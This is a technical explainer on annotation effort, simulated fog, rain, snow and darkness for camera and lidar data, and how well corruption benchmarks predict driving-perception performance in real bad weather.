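Brödermann and colleagues sorted the MUSES images into four levels of difficulty, from easy (3 hours each) to very hard (8 hours 40 minutes), and gave the time for each step at each level. Adding these up shows where the hours went:

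| Step | Hours (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the draft | 3,600 | 30% |
| Checking the draft | 2,100 | 18% |
| Drawing the revision | 2,600 | 22% |
| Checking the revision | 3,500 | 30% |

For each check, a different annotator looked for mistakes and corrected them. Checking took almost half of the total time, so an estimate that covers only the initial labeling may be about half the real figure.

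Brödermann and colleagues report an average of 4.6 hours per image, but 11,827 hours divided by 2,500 images is 4.7. They don't explain the difference, which is too large to come from rounding. Their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 11,827 hours but covers only 2,347 images, or 5.0 hours each, so the total may leave out the time spent on the other 153. The 4.6 average could come from an earlier count of the hours, or from dividing the same total by about 2,570 images, perhaps including some that the team later dropped.

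Cordts and colleagues reported that labeling a Cityscapes image took a little over 1.5 hours, including quality control. An ACDC image took about twice as long and a MUSES image about three times as long. The weather explains only part of the difference, because ACDC and MUSES images also went through a second stage that Cityscapes images did not. The MUSES draft and its check alone took 2.4 hours per image, which is a fairer figure to compare with Cityscapes, although the teams also used different tools and standards.

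### How the revision changes a weather score

The extra hours affect the test result as well as the quality of the labels. Brödermann and colleagues trained one camera-only model on the revised labels and scored it against both versions of the ground truth. They used panoptic quality, a score for labelling pixels and separating objects at the same time. It matches predicted regions with true ones that they overlap by more than half, adds up the overlaps (intersection over union), and divides the sum by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed regions. The results, in percent, were:

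| Ground truth | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 57.9 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 51.7 |
| Revision | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |

Every score falls, because the revision adds labels in places where the model often fails, but scores fall more in fog, in rain and at night. Fog seems to lower the model's score by 0.7 points compared with clear weather when measured against the draft labels, and by 2.3 points against the revised ones. The loss in rain rises from 0.9 to 3.4 points, and the loss at night compared with day rises from 6.6 to 10.0. A tester with single-stage labels would have concluded that fog and rain hardly affect this model.

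This argument depends on the added labels being right. Brödermann and colleagues tested them indirectly by training one segmentation model on the draft labels and another on the revised ones. The model trained on the revised labels scored 3.3 points of mIoU higher on MUSES and 2.0 points higher on ACDC, while the two did about equally well on Cityscapes. The ACDC result is the better evidence because ACDC is a different dataset with its own labels, so the added MUSES labels would be unlikely to improve scores there if they were mostly guesses.

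Some models also output a confidence value for each pixel, which can be tested against the regions the annotators marked as uncertain. ACDC's score for this rewards a model for marking a pixel as uncertain where the annotators were uncertain too, and penalises it for doing so where the image is clear. To see how much the segmentation network RefineNet could gain, the ACDC team supplied it with the annotators' uncertain regions. Its score rose from 52.2 to 61.1 percent at night, but only from 66.4 to 67.9 in rain. When the team used the network's own confidence instead, the score dropped slightly in both conditions. The network's confidence was evidently a poor guide to which parts of the image were unreadable, and this matters most at night.

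### When cheap labels are wrong

BDD100K has no matching daytime images for its night scenes, and most of its night images have badly flawed labels. The Dark Zurich team, which found the errors, noted that sky was often labeled "building".

Such errors can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose a night image has 100 pixels, of which 30 are sky, 40 are building and 30 are road, and an annotator labels 10 of the sky pixels as building because they are dark. A model that gets every pixel right scores only 20 / 30 = 0.67 for sky and 40 / 50 = 0.80 for building, while a model that makes the annotator's mistake gets a perfect score. Models trained on daytime images could easily make this mistake because they are bad at recognising a night sky. HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 0.1 percent for sky on ACDC's night images.

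Annotators who work from lidar have a similar problem in fog. In MUSES, an average lidar scan has about 63,000 points in clear weather and 41,000 in fog. Beyond 40 metres the loss is proportionally much larger, from about 8,000 points to 1,400. In fog, 43 percent of the labelled objects have fewer than ten lidar points. Nobody can draw an accurate 3D box around a car from so few points, so Brödermann and colleagues labelled the camera images instead, where distant cars were sometimes still visible.

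If a tester uses 3D boxes drawn from foggy lidar data, the ground truth will omit the cars that the lidar missed. The test won't penalise a lidar detector for missing those cars, but it will count a false alarm each time another detector finds one with radar or a camera, so it could favour the wrong sensor.

### Letting networks vote

Labeling is much cheaper if software labels most of the pixels. Jin, Fatemi and colleagues (2021), in *RaidaR*, labeled 5,000 rainy street images from the Vancouver area this way. Four segmentation networks vote on the class of each pixel, with votes worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The software accepts a class if its votes reach 0.7. Annotators label the remaining pixels, 24.8 percent on average, and check the rest for mistakes.

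Jin and colleagues say that this cuts labelling time by a factor of 10 to 20, but their own timed comparison shows a factor of about six. Five people took 53.8 minutes per image to label ten images from scratch, then 8.6 minutes per image to label the same images with the software's help. Even the factor of six may be slightly too high, since the annotators already knew the images the second time.

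| Dataset | How people labelled it | Time per image | Images | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | by hand, clear weather | 1.5 hours | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| ACDC | by hand, two stages | 3.3 hours | 4,006 | 13,200 |
| MUSES | by hand, two stages | 4.7 hours | 2,500 | 11,827 |
| RaidaR | network votes, then by hand | 8.6 minutes | 5,000 | 720 |

The RaidaR total is an estimate from that small trial, but the saving is clearly large. The accuracy of the labels is harder to judge. Jin and colleagues relabelled 200 Cityscapes images with their method, and less than 2.1 percent of the pixels differed from the original labels. That is a good result, but Cityscapes shows clear weather, and the public version of the network with the largest vote, Vpred, was trained on it, so the check doesn't measure how often the method mislabels images of rain.

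The software also never accepts a class that Vpred rejects, because the other three networks' votes add up to only 0.6. Jin and colleagues chose these weights because they let the software settle 75.2 percent of the pixels, compared with 57.1 percent if all votes counted equally. Settling more pixels saves work, but the software may also label more of them wrongly. Annotators could correct these mistakes, but they will probably miss some when checking a plausible label on a blurred image with no clear image for comparison.

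The scores on RaidaR give some reason for concern about its labels. On RaidaR's rainy images, Vpred reaches 70.3 percent mIoU when trained on Cityscapes alone and 71.5 percent when trained on RaidaR, a gain of only 1.2 points. On ACDC's rainy images, training on rain raises DeepLabv3+ from 50.0 to 73.5 percent. The rain in RaidaR may be easier, since the team first removed images that drops had heavily blocked. But if the voting networks learned mainly from clear images, some of their typical mistakes may also have become ground truth, which would raise the score of any model that makes the same mistakes.

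Jin and colleagues also tested HMSA, a network not used for the labelling, and found the same small gain (72.4 against 73.6). This makes easy rain the more likely explanation but doesn't settle the question, because HMSA was also trained on Cityscapes and may make similar mistakes.

### Does the labeller fail where the model fails?

Gohari and colleagues automated most of the labelling. They used SAM3, a large vision model that finds objects from a written prompt, to label the X-CAR images that nobody had labelled by hand. SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, so they trained YOLOv8, a much faster detector, on its labels. This raised YOLOv8's AP on the 750 hand-labelled images from 34.2 to 50.2 percent, averaged over the 24 combinations of route and bad weather or difficult light.

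The team used the automatic labels only for training and tested against human labels. This is safer than the reverse, because harmful errors in training labels lower the score, while errors in test labels can hide a failure. The gain may still be somewhat overstated, because the team kept the 750 test images out of the training set but doesn't mention removing neighboring images, which can be from as little as half a second away on the same drive.

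Testing a detector against SAM3's output would also remove the need for hand labels, but whether this works depends on which objects SAM3 misses. Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians. SAM3 finds 80 and the detector finds 70, so the detector's true miss rate is 30 percent.

Suppose a recording contains 100 pedestrians, of whom the labeller marks 80 and the detector finds 70. If their misses are unrelated, the detector finds 56 of the 80 labelled pedestrians. Its measured miss rate is 30 percent, which is correct, though the 14 unlabelled pedestrians it finds count as false alarms. But if the detector also misses all 20 pedestrians that the labeller missed, it finds 70 of the 80, and its measured miss rate is only 12.5 percent because the test leaves out 20 of its 30 misses.

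The results of Gohari and colleagues suggest that SAM3 and the original YOLOv8 often share failures. Their AP scores have a correlation of about 0.82 across the 24 combinations. Both models score lowest on unlit highways, where SAM3 reaches 26.8 percent and YOLOv8 12.9 percent. In highway fog, however, YOLOv8 has its second-lowest score, 16.8 percent, while SAM3 reaches 55.7 percent, close to its average. SAM3's labels can therefore reveal many of YOLOv8's failures in highway fog, but they are much less reliable on unlit highways.

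These are averages over 30 images, so they can't show whether the two models miss the same cars and pedestrians. Both might do badly on dark highways but make different mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely with the retrained YOLOv8, which learned from SAM3's labels and produces very similar detections. It doesn't copy every error, since in one foggy scene it left out a vehicle that SAM3 had wrongly reported. But a test against SAM3's labels would have counted that correct omission as a miss.

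To measure how often the labeller and the detector miss the same objects, a tester can have people relabel a random sample of the bad-weather images, using clear images or video to help them, and count the objects that both missed. The sample has to include images on which the labeller and the detector agree, because reviewing only their disagreements would save time but would not find a pedestrian that both had overlooked.

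## How simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness are made

Simulated corruptions avoid most of this labelling work. The methods for making them differ mainly in how they treat distance. The simplest add the same fog to near and far objects, while the more physically realistic ones calculate how much light is lost between each object and the sensor.

### Overlays that ignore distance

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their corruptions for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so their fog has to do without them. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of their code. To make fog, the code generates a random cloud texture with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid from coarse to fine. Each new value is the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink with each pass. The code then mixes the texture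 into the photograph. If the brightest pixel in the image is white, the formula is

I = (x + c f) / (1 + c)

where x is the original brightness of a pixel (from 0 for black to 1 for white), f is the texture at that pixel and c is the strength. The image keeps a share 1 / (1 + c) of its original contrast. The last column of the table gives the distance at which real fog with a visibility of 150 metres would fade an object equally.

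| Severity | c | Contrast kept | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 46 m |
| 2 | 2.0 | 33% | 55 m |
| 3 | 2.5 | 29% | 63 m |
| 4 | 2.5 | 29% | 63 m |
| 5 | 3.0 | 25% | 69 m |

At severity 1, the simulated fog leaves every object with 40 percent of its contrast, regardless of distance. In real fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian 5 metres away would keep 90 percent and a truck 200 metres away about 2 percent. The simulation therefore removes too much contrast from near objects and too little from distant ones. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in the roughness of the texture. The texture can also darken the image. Where the texture value f is close to 0, a white wall at severity 3 drops to 29 percent brightness, whereas real daytime fog makes dark things paler.

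For snow, the code fills an image with random noise, enlarges it so that the specks become flakes, deletes everything below a threshold and blurs the rest in a roughly downward direction. It whitens the photograph, then adds the flakes and a copy of them rotated by 180 degrees. The whitening affects the underside of a car as much as its roof, and no snow settles on the road. From the lowest severity to the highest, the enlargement factors are 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5, so the flakes don't grow steadily with severity.

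The frost corruption is a weighted sum of the image and a random crop from a photograph of ice. At severity 5 the weights are 0.6 for the image and 0.75 for the ice, and the code clips any value that exceeds white. The brightness corruption raises every pixel's brightness by 0.1 to 0.5, so it imitates overexposure rather than dusk.

The 15 standard corruptions include neither rain nor night. The closest to rain is an extra corruption called spatter, which puts turquoise water drops on the image at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at 4 and 5. A plot of a model's score against spatter severity therefore compares two different substances.

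Many programs simulate darkness by adding noise. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the random variation that a camera records when it collects little light. The shot noise of Hendrycks and Dietterich works on the same principle. The code treats a white pixel as c photons on average, draws a random count and divides it by c. For a white pixel, the typical error is 20 percent of its brightness when c is 25 and 45 percent when c is 5. MultiCorrupt sets c to 25, 12 and 5 for its three levels of darkness, the same values as severities 2 to 4 of shot noise. The resulting images are grainy like night images, but they still have shadows cast by the sun and lack glare from headlamps.

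Overlays are still in use. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, made fog, snow and rain by blending noise or degradation layers into camera images and adjusting brightness and contrast. They corrupted the matching lidar data by removing points, adding outliers, and stretching or deforming parts of the point cloud. The missing points and outliers resemble fog's effects on lidar, but stretching has no obvious counterpart in weather.

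### Fog that thickens with distance

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* introduced Foggy Cityscapes, which applies a standard optical model of fog to Cityscapes photographs. The brightness of each pixel becomes

I = R t + L (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

R is the pixel's brightness in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog (the atmospheric light), d is the distance to the object and β is the attenuation coefficient. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the fog's light is added with weight 1 − t. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3 / β. The overlay formula of Hendrycks and Dietterich is the same equation with a constant t and a random texture in place of L.

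Suppose a dark car 50 metres away has a brightness of 0.2 and the road surface behind it has a brightness of 0.4. An ordinary digital image has 255 brightness steps, so the two differ by 51 steps in clear air. With β = 0.02 per metre (visibility of 150 metres), t = exp(−1) = 0.37, and the difference shrinks to 19 steps. With β = 0.06 per metre (visibility of 50 metres), t = exp(−3) = 0.05, and the difference shrinks to 2 or 3 steps.

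The formula is simple, but it needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes has estimates from its stereo camera, with large holes and severe errors. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* describes how to repair them:

1. Discard the distance wherever matching pixels in the left and right images differ too much in colour.
2. Divide the image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, and fit a flat surface to each patch with enough valid distances.
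3. Give every other patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. Calculate t, then smooth it in a way that preserves the edges in the photograph.

If step 3 matches a patch of grey car to grey road, part of the car gets the wrong fog. The smoothing can also cause errors by treating a colour pattern as a change in distance. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduced both problems by using the Cityscapes labels to find the outlines of objects. The fog is more accurate as a result, though a model could conceivably benefit from fog whose edges follow the ground truth. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) needed no repair because it added fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is exact.

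Adding fog to an image doesn't remove the effects of sunlight. Most Cityscapes images have clear skies and sharp shadows, so they don't make convincing foggy scenes. The Foggy Cityscapes team kept only overcast scenes in which the software had taken the fog's brightness from a pixel of sky, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images. A tester who applies the same formula to every image in a clear-weather dataset will get many scenes with both fog and hard shadows.

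The formula for simulating fog fades the camera's noise along with the object, because both are part of the original photograph. A real camera adds its noise after the light has crossed the fog. A car that differs from the road by 3 brightness steps may therefore disappear in the noise of a real image but stay visible in a simulated one, where the noise has faded too. As a result, distant objects may be easier to detect in simulated fog than in real fog of the same density.

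The team tested its simulated fog by using it as training data. A segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 34.9 percent mIoU on the real fog of Foggy Driving, and further training on 498 simulated images raised this to 37.8 percent. A cruder repair, which filled each gap in the distance data with the nearest known distance, gave 36.2 percent, so accurate distances matter. But this is a weak test of whether the fog has the right density, because training with a visibility of 600 metres gave 37.6 percent, almost the same as the 37.8 percent with 300 metres.

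### Why lidar loses more than a camera

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the strength of its echo falls by a factor of exp(−2 α R), where R is the distance and α is the attenuation coefficient. For the car at 50 metres:

| | α or β = 0.02 per metre | α or β = 0.06 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast left in the camera image | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Echo left for the lidar | 0.14 | 0.0025 |

The lidar still registers the car if the echo exceeds its detection limit. Suppose the echo in clear air is 50 times the limit. In the thinner fog the echo is still about 7 times the limit, but in the denser fog it is an eighth of the limit, so the point is lost. The lidar might still detect a reflective road sign at the same distance. For FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues used this law with α = 0.06. At 36 metres, that leaves 1.3 percent of the echo, and the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from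 farther away.

Using one coefficient for both sensors is an approximation, because lidars use infrared light and the effect of fog on each wavelength depends on the size of the fog's droplets. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared fog calculated from visibility alone with fog calculated from droplet sizes. Detection results were comparable in moderate fog, but in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, the paper reports a drop of about 10 percent in accuracy for cars.

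### Echoes from droplets and flakes

Fog also sends light back to the lidar. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to add this effect to any clear-weather lidar dataset. For each point, the program calculates the weakened echo from the object and the echo from the fog in front of it. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point to a nearer position in the fog; otherwise the point stays in place and its intensity falls. A car in the scene can therefore lose points while a false cloud of points builds up around the sensor, as happened in the fog chamber tests of Bijelic and colleagues.

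The snowfall model in MultiCorrupt places individual flakes at random and treats them as opaque spheres. A flake in the lidar beam can therefore return an echo and hide whatever is behind it. The model also calculates how wet ground reflects the pulse.

LISA (lidar light scattering augmentation) simulates both rain and snow. The version used in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) scatters virtual drops or flakes along the beam according to known size distributions and compares their echoes with the one from the real object. It deletes a point when the remaining echo falls below the sensor's noise. Anand and colleagues' own intensity model calculates attenuation as α = 1.45 r^0.64, where r is the precipitation rate in millimetres per hour. At 30 millimetres per hour this gives 12.8. They don't state the unit,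 but it is presumably per kilometre, since 12.8 per metre would block the beam within half a metre. If so, 28 percent of the echo from a car 50 metres away would remain.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, tested whether such data look real to a neural network. They applied LISA's rain and snow and the fog of Hahner and colleagues to KITTI. They also trained one network to recognise real snow and another to recognise real fog, and ran both on KITTI scans. The networks classified 97.1 percent of the scans correctly for snow and 92.6 percent for fog. (There were 14,962 scans, exactly twice the number in the KITTI set, so half of them were probably the clear originals.)

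Li and colleagues conclude that the simulated data are very similar to real data. The snow result fits this, because the network did about equally well on real snow (99.1 percent) and simulated snow. But the fog network did worse on real data (80.0 percent) than on simulated data, possibly because simulated fog is more uniform or more obvious than real fog. A network may also need only one clue, such as points close to the sensor, and would then classify a scan correctly even if the scan were wrong in every other way.

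The rain results are stranger. Li and colleagues found the effect of rain too subtle for a classifier to detect, so they compared simulated and real rain by eye. Yet simulated rain lowered the AP of eight car detectors by an average of 26 points, against 2 points for fog:

| Loss of AP at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 27.1 | 26.8 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| Snow | 26.9 | 30.9 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
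| Fog | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

Real rain should lower the score more as it gets heavier. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated loss may stay constant because many KITTI points have a recorded intensity of zero, and the simulation handles these points the same way at every severity. If so, the table measures a mismatch between the software and the dataset more than the effect of rain. A tester can look for such faults by running the simulation with a rain rate of zero and checking that the score matches the one on the original data.

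### Building the whole street

A full simulator creates the street as well as the weather, so the software has the exact position of every object. Several datasets use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Panwar and colleagues describe SHIFT, with over 2.5 million frames, as the largest. Its weather varies continuously, but it doesn't show the same scene at several fixed fog densities. Adver-City has about 24,000 frames and a single fog level. It is for collective perception, in which several vehicles or roadside units share what they detect. SCOPE is also for collective perception and has three densities of physically based fog for both cameras and lidar.

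FogDrive has 132,996 frames from 666 scenes, each in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Panwar and colleagues took clear images, exact distances and lidar scans from the CARLA simulator, then added fog using the camera formula and the lidar method of Hahner and colleagues instead of CARLA's own fog. They left the radar data unchanged because fog droplets are at most about a hundredth of the radar's 4-millimetre wavelength and hardly weaken its signal.

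Half of the scenes are at night, which a simulator can handle better than an overlay because it can remove the sun and light the street with lamps. The fog formula is less suitable at night because it gives fog the same brightness everywhere, which is generally accurate only by day. At night, fog glows around headlamps and street lights and stays dark elsewhere, but Panwar and colleagues give only one formula for both day and night.

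For their realism check, Panwar and colleagues compared the vehicle boxes in 8,096 images with the simulator's separate record of which pixels belong to vehicles. The boxes covered at least 99 percent of vehicles within about 40 metres and 87.8 percent overall. This shows that the labels are sound, but it does not test whether the fog is realistic. The researchers advise users to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

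One of their results suggests that the simulated fog may be easy for detectors to handle. A detector trained and tested on clear images reached an AP of 69.2 percent, but the same type of detector trained and tested in moderate fog reached 71.6 percent. Panwar and colleagues explain that the fog fades the background without completely hiding any labelled vehicle, because the labels and the visibility both extend to 100 metres. Detectors may well learn easily to spot a faint vehicle against smooth grey. Real fog comes with camera noise, drops on the glass and uneven density, so the same improvement would be surprising on the road.

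### Weather learned from examples

A neural network can learn what weather looks like from recordings, without a formula for every effect. Liu and colleagues generate lidar scans this way and list two systems for camera images. DriveGen uses a text-to-image model, and DriveFlow adapts rectified flow, a related technique. The main risk for testers is that a network that repaints a whole image can also change its content. If it paints over a distant cyclist, the old label remains, and the detector's failure to find the cyclist counts as a miss even though the cyclist is no longer in the image. People therefore need to compare at least a sample of the repainted images with their labels.

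Anand and colleagues limit this risk by letting a network change only the intensity of lidar points. They start with computer-generated clear-weather scans and use LISA's physics to add false points and delete those that would be lost. Their network then adjusts the intensities to resemble those in real snow from CADC or real rain from Boreas, another Canadian dataset. Training rewards the network when a second network, trained to distinguish real from generated intensities, mistakes its output for real data. It also penalises intensities that are far from the values that physics predicts from distance, material, angle and attenuation.

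Anand and colleagues compare the generated intensities with real ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They report 0.27 for their network in snow and 10.48 for physics alone, but these figures aren't comparable. For the first, the network took real CADC data as input and reproduced CADC intensities. The second compares CADC with a computer-generated city, so it includes every difference between the two places and sensors.

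Their detection test is more informative. They trained the same 3D detector on different data and measured its AP for cars in real CADC snow:

| Training frames | AP, 70 percent overlap |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated, physics only | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated, learned intensity | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, physics only | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, learned intensity | 37.7 |
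| 4,000 real | 45.2 |

Adding physics-only data to the real frames gains less than 1 point, while adding the learned version gains 8. But the network was trained on 5,000 CADC frames, so it may have learned the characteristics of that lidar as well as those of snow. The low scores without real frames also show how much the simulated scans differ from CADC's, whatever the cause. Anand and colleagues had no suitable labelled recordings of rain, so they tested on simulated rain, which can't confirm that the simulation is realistic.

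Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniLiDAR*, generate complete lidar scans from a short text such as "a driving scene with falling snow and low visibility". They use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data by removing a little of the noise at a time. The model can also imitate a lidar with fewer beams, or one mounted on a drone or a walking robot. They report that adding the generated scans to the training data improves segmentation and detection.

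OmniLiDAR learned weather effects from physics-based simulations, not from recordings. It can generate snowy scenes with new layouts, but these add no information about how snow behaves and are likely to repeat any errors in the simulations. A scan generated from text also has no clear-weather original to take labels from, so the labels have to come from somewhere else.

### The main benchmark suites

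Cityscapes-C, by Michaelis and colleagues, uses the overlays of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Robo3D and the KITTI suite by Li and colleagues alter only lidar scans. MultiCorrupt changes the camera and lidar data together and derives its image fog from its lidar fog settings, so that visibility is the same for both sensors. A 2023 suite by Dong and colleagues has 27 corruptions for 3D detection with cameras and lidar. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (Fang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveWeather, which is mainly for software that cleans up images but includes several effects that the other suites lack.

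| Suite | Sensors | Corruptions | Weather and light | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | camera | 15 | fog, snow, frost, brightness | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | lidar | 25 | fog, rain, snow | 5 |
| Dong and colleagues | camera, lidar | 27 | fog, rain, snow, strong sunlight | 5 |
| Robo3D | lidar | 8 | fog, snow, wet ground | 3 |
| MultiCorrupt | cameras, lidar | 10 | fog, snow, brightness, darkness | 3 |
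| Liao and colleagues | cameras, lidar | 6 | fog, rain, snow, brightness, darkness | 3 |
| DriveWeather | camera | 7 | dense fog, rain with fog, overcast, rain streaks, puddles, droplets, glare | 5 |

Most of the remaining corruptions imitate faults such as blur, missing lidar beams or a camera that has slipped out of position. In the suite by Li and colleagues, some change the objects themselves. Slanting each object's shape lowers AP by 40 points, far more than fog does. A suite's overall average is therefore a poor measure of performance in bad weather, and testers should look at the scores for fog, rain and snow separately.

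MultiCorrupt is unusual in specifying weather in physical units. Its fog limits visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and its snow falls at 5, 35 or 70 millimetres per hour, so a tester can consider whether a vehicle will encounter such conditions.

The suites also calculate robustness differently. Michaelis and colleagues divide a detector's average AP over all corruptions and severities by its AP on clear data. Beemelmanns and colleagues use a similar ratio, but Li and colleagues subtract the corrupted score from the clear one. If one detector falls from 80 to 60 percent and another from 40 to 25, the first is more robust by the ratio, because it keeps 75 percent of its score while the second keeps 62.5 percent. The second is more robust by subtraction, because it loses 15 points instead of 20. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image-recognition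 network, so that hard corruptions don't dominate the average.

### What the clear scene's labels get right and wrong

Testers can reuse the clear scene's labels to compare results for the same car at several fog densities. They can also use the distances from which the fog was made to group pixels by how far away they are. In the Foggy Cityscapes experiments, training on simulated fog helped most with pixels more than 50 metres away. Testers can rarely make this comparison with real fog, because few foggy recordings have accurate distances for every pixel.

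The labels also include objects that are no longer visible. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the dark car from the earlier example, placed 100 metres away, differs from the road by about an eighth of one brightness step, so rounding practically removes it from the image. The ground truth still contains the car, so the detector is scored as having missed it. FogDrive labels vehicles up to 100 metres away, but its lidar detects almost nothing beyond 36 metres in dense fog. Panwar and colleagues therefore limited their 3D tests to 40 metres in each direction. Over a wider area, the same detector would have scored lower because the labels would have included more vehicles that the lidar could not detect.

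Recorded datasets have the opposite bias, because annotators can't label objects that the weather hides. Suppose fog completely hides three of ten pedestrians, and a detector finds six of the other seven. Its miss rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, if the labels come from the clear scene, but 1 out of 7, or 14 percent, if they come from the foggy image. To make the figures comparable, a tester can use the simulation's value of t to sort objects into visible and hidden groups, and report each group separately.

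In lidar data labelled point by point, a simulation that moves a point from a car to a droplet must also change its label from "car" to noise. Otherwise, the test counts a model as correct when it labels a point in empty air as part of a car. Snow can also make image labels wrong. If it covers the kerb, the boundary between road and sidewalk labelled in the clear image may no longer be visible in the snowy one.

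### Effects that most methods leave out

Most camera methods simulate weather in the air but omit drops, ice, dirt and moving wipers on the glass in front of the lens. A single drop can blur a pedestrian who would still be visible through thin fog. DriveWeather includes drops, puddles and glare, each at five severities. Its 29,750 image pairs build on A-BDD, an earlier set of 63,700 images. Fang and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and removed those that didn't line up.

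Simulated weather usually leaves the ground dry and bare. Robo3D and MultiCorrupt simulate wet ground for lidar, but few camera methods add reflections to the road, and hardly any cover it with snow. Few methods simulate spray from other vehicles either, though Anand and colleagues mention a simulator that produces it for lidar. Spray depends on speed and on the vehicle ahead, so a program that alters single images has little information to base it on.

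Many suites also corrupt each image separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every photograph its own random fog, which adds useful variety to a test of single images. In a video, fog made this way would jump from frame to frame, and on a car with several cameras it would change abruptly where two views meet. A system that tracks objects over time would face a disturbance that real fog doesn't cause.

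Leaving radar data unchanged is reasonable when simulating fog but not rain, which affected the radar in tests by Sezgin and colleagues. If a simulation adds rain only to the camera and lidar data, a system that combines all three sensors still gets clean radar data, so its score will probably be too high.

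## Whether corruption scores predict scores in real weather

A simulated corruption can be useful without looking much like real weather. Developers need it to rank models correctly, and safety engineers need it to predict how far a model's score will drop. Studies of object detection in 2019 and of segmentation in 2025 concluded that corruption scores do predict scores in real weather. There is fairly good evidence that corruption scores can separate strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that they can help choose between similar models or estimate the size of the drop.

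### One detector in real rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues tested this with BDD100K, whose labels include the weather in each image. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on clear-weather images and tested it on 725 clear, 725 rainy and 725 snowy ones. They kept the sets the same size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. They left out fog because only 13 validation images showed it. To test the effect of darkness, they trained the detector on daytime images and tested it on both daytime and nighttime ones.

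The detector's AP was 27.8 percent in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. It was 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding images repainted in the style of artworks to the training data raised AP by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, and left the clear-weather score almost unchanged. The same addition had raised AP by 5.0 points on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that performance on simulated corruptions predicts performance in real weather.

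Real scores improve in all three conditions, as the simulated score does, but the real gains are 5 to 12 times smaller. Michaelis and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gain of 0.4 points on 725 images could be chance. The simulated and real results also come from different detectors, one group trained on Cityscapes and the other on BDD100K. The study therefore compares ways of training a detector and doesn't test whether a trained detector's simulated score predicts its performance in real snow.

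Michaelis and colleagues also counted Foggy Cityscapes as a test of real-world distortions, although its fog is simulated. The results (AP in percent) are still useful, because they show how a ranking can depend on the density of the fog:

| Training images | Clear | Visibility 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
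| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

In thin simulated fog, the detector trained on standard images scores 4 points higher than the one trained only on repainted images, but in the densest fog it scores almost 4 points lower. In real snow, the standard detector scores 4.9 points higher. A tester who had used only the densest simulated fog would have expected the opposite. Most recorded datasets don't state the visibility, so the tester often can't tell which density of simulated fog to compare them with.

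### Segmentation models on ACDC

Agnihotri and colleagues compared many more models. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on Cityscapes validation images with the 15 standard corruptions applied at severity 3. They then scored the same models on the real fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of scores.

The square of r is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line prediction from the simulated scores accounts for. The last column of the table estimates how often two models picked at random would rank in the same order on both tests. The estimate is 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π, which is the exact probability if the scores follow a joint normal distribution. A simulated test with no predictive value would get 50 percent.

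| Simulated corruption | Real condition | r | r² | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

The result for the mean also holds for other segmentation scores, such as the share of pixels that a model labels correctly. A model's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicts its ACDC score slightly better than the mean does.

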